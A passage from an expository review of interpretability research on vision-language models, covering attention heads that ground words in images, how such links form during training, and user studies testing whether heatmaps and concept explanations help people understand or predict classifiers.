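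The model thus turns a visual selection into a concept first and produces a word for it later. The concept is not entirely neutral between languages, because the words that best matched the gaze heads' output were always English or Chinese.

The 32 "gaze heads" may be better described as heads for reading letters than as heads for reading images in general. Gandikota and colleagues found them with a task about single letters. When each panel instead contained a three-letter word that the model had to write out, giving these heads the other picture's values produced that picture's word in only 1.4% of cases and its first letter in another 15.8%. Searches with shapes or drawn objects found partly different heads.

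### How the link forms during training

All these experiments used fully trained models, but Wu and colleagues followed the link between scenes and words while small models were learning it. In their transformers, the advantage of a matching scene at first tracked how often the scene word and the spoken word had occurred together. The advantage kept growing even as this relationship weakened. In the LSTMs, which gained almost nothing from the scene, the relationship grew steadily stronger.

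Wu and colleagues then looked for heads that bring information from the scene to the place where the model predicts the spoken word. They estimated the influence of each attention weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the model's error. A head counted as an aggregate head if at least 30% of its total influence ran from the scene word to the position just before the spoken word. They compared the model's surprisal with these heads switched off and with the same number of random heads switched off:

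| Training steps | Aggregate heads (average) | Surprisal, nothing changed | Aggregate heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

At the last step, switching off about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, raised surprisal by 0.85, which corresponds to reducing the probability of the correct word to about 43% of its original value. Wu and colleagues also identified heads that gather information into the scene word, but switching those off did no harm.

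A second version of the test used photographs and dialogues about them. For the mismatching condition, an image generator painted over the object that the word referred to. A head now counted as an aggregate head if at least 70% of its influence on the text came from image patches inside the object's box. After 300,000 steps, surprisal was 7.69 with nothing changed, 8.11 with the same number of random heads turned off, and 8.96 with the aggregate heads turned off. About a third of the increase therefore came from losing that number of heads, whichever they were, and the rest was specific to heads that connect the object to the word.

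It is less clear how far this applies to full-sized VLMs. Wu and colleagues found many heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but did not systematically test the effect of removing them. In the larger version of the same model, redirecting the best gaze-head candidates reached only 39.0%. An attention pattern that resembles grounding may affect the answer less than its appearance suggests.

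### Pointing and visual markers

Some VLMs learn to write the coordinates of each object before they answer. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied one of them, Molmo-7B. While the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention focused on that object, although nobody had trained the attention directly. The match was closest in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with that for another, the model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates. If the replacement came from an object later in the sequence, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between.

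Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL either to answer directly or to point to the objects first. One task was to determine whether a picture contained a particular coloured letter, such as a green T. Without pointing, the original model attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, such as a green L or a red T. Training it to point first moved much of this attention to the target.

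Both versions learned to find a single target almost perfectly, but only the pointing version succeeded on pictures with more targets, which should have been easier. In a counting task, the models trained on pictures with at most ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15 objects, the direct-answer version's accuracy fell as low as 0%, while the pointing version still did well. The pointing version's training answers also named each object's colour and shape, so this comparison alone doesn't separate the benefit of giving coordinates from the benefit of describing objects one at a time. On photographs, the pointing version generalised better to larger counts, but both versions had difficulty even with the numbers they had trained on.

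Visual markers, such as a different letter on each object, could also help. Assouel and colleagues found that the position signal was stronger when objects had more distinct features, and a marker gives each object a feature that no other object has. If a red square is labeled A and a red circle is labeled B, a question about "A" matches only one place. But the model then only has to match a letter to a place, which is easier than working out which red object is the square.

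### Why averaged attention can fail in the same kind of model

The success of gaze heads may seem to conflict with the audit of chest X-rays in which averaged attention hardly predicted which patches mattered to a VLM's answer. Averaging over heads can explain part of the difference. Suppose a question is about panel 4, and 100 gaze heads each give 0.30 of their attention to it and none to panel 1. The other 1,052 heads give 0.02 to panel 4 and 0.06 to panel 1, whatever the question. The averages are then:

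panel 4: (100 × 0.30 + 1,052 × 0.02) / 1,152 = 0.044

panel 1: (100 × 0 + 1,052 × 0.06) / 1,152 = 0.055

The averaged heatmap is brighter on panel 1, although every gaze head attends to panel 4. Choosing heads by how their attention changes with the question avoids this problem.

The images also differ. A comic panel fills about a sixth of the picture and shows a distinct scene, while a small nodule may cover only a few patches and look much like the tissue around it. On COCO, redirecting the gaze heads worked less well for small objects, and even the smallest ones in the test were 27 pixels across. A model that has not learned to recognise a nodule could also attend to it without naming it, as Qwen3-VL did when it attended to a Q and answered "O".

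Gandikota and Bau forced the heads to attend to one panel, which shows that their attention can determine the answer. The X-ray audit instead left attention unchanged and measured whether it had picked out the patches that the answer depended on. Heads that can determine the answer when forced could still fail to pick out those patches if the answer usually reaches the output by another route as well. This happened when Qwen3-VL answered correctly without its gaze heads.

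Gandikota and Bau did not test any medical models. A researcher could apply their score to a medical VLM by asking about several findings in the same X-ray and selecting the heads whose attention moves to the correct finding each time. Redirecting those heads' attention on new X-rays would show whether the model's answers change accordingly.

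## What people conclude from heatmaps and labels

Viewers usually have to put a heatmap into words themselves, so several groups have tested what people conclude from explanations. They asked people questions with known answers, such as what the model used, whether it was right, or what it would predict for a new picture.

### Picture or caption?

Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this kind using the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with which they had checked TCAV. They had already estimated how much each network relied on the picture, so they could compare people's judgements with an approximately correct answer.

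They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and used two of the networks. In one network's training images, the captions always named the right class. In the other's, the captions were all random words, so reading them could not help. Each person judged only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of an image. In each task, people saw four images with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were on ten-point scales and how confident they were on a five-point scale.

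People correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings either showed no reliable difference or favoured the wrong answer. For cabs, both networks relied more on the picture, but people rated the caption as more important to the network trained with correct captions and saw no clear difference for the one trained with random words. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not.

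People were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence didn't help predict whether an answer was correct. For example, if they were very confident in 30% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones, 52% of the confident answers would be right, the same as for all answers.

The experiment covered only two kinds of saliency map, and neither was Grad-CAM. Participants didn't see the TCAV scores, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have understood those better than the maps.

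### Is the model right?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each and compared four methods. Two of them, Grad-CAM and BagNet, use heatmaps. BagNet is a classifier that scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match regions of the image to prototypes, which are patches from training images.

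In one task, people saw a bird, a model's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to use the explanation.

| Explanation | Accepted when the model was right | Accepted when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

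People accepted most of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. If a model is right 80% of the time, then at the acceptance rates for Grad-CAM, a prediction that someone accepts after seeing the heatmap has about an 81% chance of being right, so the person's approval is almost no evidence that the prediction is correct.

In a second task, people saw explanations for four possible species and were asked which species was correct. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected by chance. They were better at identifying which species the model had chosen, doing so 53.6% of the time even when the model was wrong. The maps therefore gave some information about the model's choice but little about whether that choice was correct. This may not be a fault in the maps, since a faithful explanation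 of a wrong prediction can look reasonable.

Giving people the correct class name did not help, and in a version with photographs of everyday things, it slightly reduced accuracy. Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that the name may lead people to prefer the map that best fits the named object. Yet in the first task, people's confidence barely correlated with how well the heatmap lined up with the object.

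*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to HIVE's design, arguing that finely graded ratings of vague qualities are unreliable and that HIVE hides the activation values that prototype models use. The HIVE researchers had simplified the models' explanations because people in pilot studies found them overwhelming. This makes the task manageable, but a method that needs simplifying may be less useful in practice than its score suggests.

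### When heatmaps help

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well people understood a model by asking them to predict its answers. In each of three sessions, people studied five images with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. They defined a method's utility as the accuracy of people who had seen its explanations divided by the accuracy of people who had seen none, averaged over the sessions. A utility above 1 means the explanations helped.

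The study recruited 1,150 people and used three classifiers. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the examples, so people could not predict its answers just by recognizing the animals. The second classified leaves that non-experts would find hard to tell apart, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
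|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Input gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradients times pixel values | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the biased classifier's answers 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% without explanations. The map that marks visually striking areas without using the model did not help, so the gain came from information about the classifier and not just from having a heatmap. On the leaves, only input gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave reliable gains, and no method helped with the foxes.

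Colin and colleagues found that scores on a deletion test, a common measure of faithfulness, did not predict which methods would be useful. The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor, and heatmaps helped less when these regions looked more alike. Their explanation is that a heatmap shows where to look but not which feature matters there. If snow is highlighted, a viewer can easily name it and apply the rule to new pictures. But when the ears of both kinds of fox are highlighted, the viewer still doesn't know whether their size, shape or colour matters.

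This explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is limited because the main comparison is between three problems that also differed in the classifier, the images and how much people already knew.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps more often made no difference to people's performance than improved it, and sometimes made it worse. People also tended to infer from a map that the model was correct.

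### Do concepts work better?

If heatmaps fail because they don't show what to look for, explanations based on concepts should do better. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 465 people, using the same procedure. ACE and CRAFT, two established methods that find concepts automatically, had utilities of only 1.01 and 0.89 for a husky and wolf classifier. The paper's own method, which looks for regions that, when blurred, switch off a feature behind the prediction, scored 1.25.

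On otters and beavers, their method scored 1.10, but people without explanations were already right about 89% of the time. On the two kinds of fox, it scored 0.98 and the other two did worse, so concepts did not help where heatmaps had failed. The study doesn't show whether concepts work better than ordinary heatmaps, because the only heatmap it tested was again one that does not depend on the model. Grad-CAM's score of 1.34 isn't directly comparable, since it came from different people and images.

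*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) also found that people had trouble with automatically discovered concepts. They could not identify which attributes of artificial creatures a model relied on.

Concept explanations can also be combined with saliency maps. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could see and correct a model's concepts reached 75% accuracy, and those who also had saliency maps reached 81.7%. The p-value was 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

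*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found that people became less likely to follow a model's correct prediction as it displayed more wrong concepts. Each wrong concept multiplied the odds of following the prediction by 0.72. If 80% of people would follow a prediction with no wrong concepts, about 74% would follow it with one and 67% with two. The effect almost disappeared when people could correct the concepts, although this analysis was exploratory.

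People may also fail to object when a concept includes something irrelevant. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks and a simulated AI's decision about whether each situation was dangerous. Five other pictures illustrated what the AI had supposedly based its decision on. If all five shared the original's background, this suggested that the AI relied on the background.

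An instruction video had warned participants that examples could be too similar. Even so, they rated the AI's performance at 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which was not a reliable difference. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same background and 40 had no clear preference. By contrast, they rated the AI at 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied.

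Participants might have noticed the background and not minded it, because they were asked how well the AI had done its job. But the result limits what we can infer from the black-border test by Achtibat and colleagues, in which concept heatmaps helped people spot a biased model. A border is easy to isolate and obviously irrelevant, whereas in the railway pictures people had to notice a repeated background and realise that the repetition was a bad sign.

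### Right predictions, wrong descriptions

Someone who can correctly predict a model's answers may still be unable to name what the model used, although correct prediction is good evidence of understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs with highlighted sections. Graphs gave participants less chance to rely on everyday visual knowledge than photographs would have. The researchers knew which section determined each answer, so they could make the highlighting overlap with it by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

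People predicted less accurately with highlighting at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some people did much better than chance. Some people whose predictions were accurate described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

The same could happen with the husky classifier. Someone who thinks it responds to white areas will often predict its answers correctly even if it actually responds to snow. Only a picture such as a husky in front of a white wall would reveal the mistake.

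### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most research on explainable AI does not include such tests. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, a review from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, found 18,254 papers on the subject, covering much more than vision. A search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation" left 253 papers, which the researchers read. Of these, 128 had tested their method on people, or 0.7% of the total. (Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* gives the number as 126.)

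The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers by hand, and their published search terms do not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which had evaluated a method with users. They point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include such a test.

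The tests were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many had participants judge little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable or which of two explanations was better.

### Preferring an unfaithful explanation

Asking people which heatmap they prefer measures plausibility. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people first tried to name an object from a heatmap and a masked image. They then saw the full image with its correct label and chose the heatmap that gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation". Someone who has just read the label "bicycle" will probably choose a map that covers the bicycle, even if the classifier relied on the road. The two radiologists in the Hyderabad audit were in a similar position.

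Agreement between viewers has the same limitation. Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to describe highlighted concepts in one or two words and measured how similar the descriptions were. If a concept vector responds to a bird's whole head but the examples draw attention to the beak, everyone may write "beak" and agree perfectly on a label that is too narrow.

People also value explanations that help them very little. In HIVE, participants would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6.2% more accurate, or 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They rated their own understanding lower after seeing how they had done on the task.

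*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) compared heatmaps, concepts and prototypes by having 24 people try mock-ups. Mock-ups are useful for studying how to present an explanation, but people's reactions to them can't show whether a real explanation is faithful. To test whether people can recognise an unfaithful explanation, researchers have to include some they know are wrong, as Baer and colleagues did. In that study, people's ratings of the explanations matched their success at predicting the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct.
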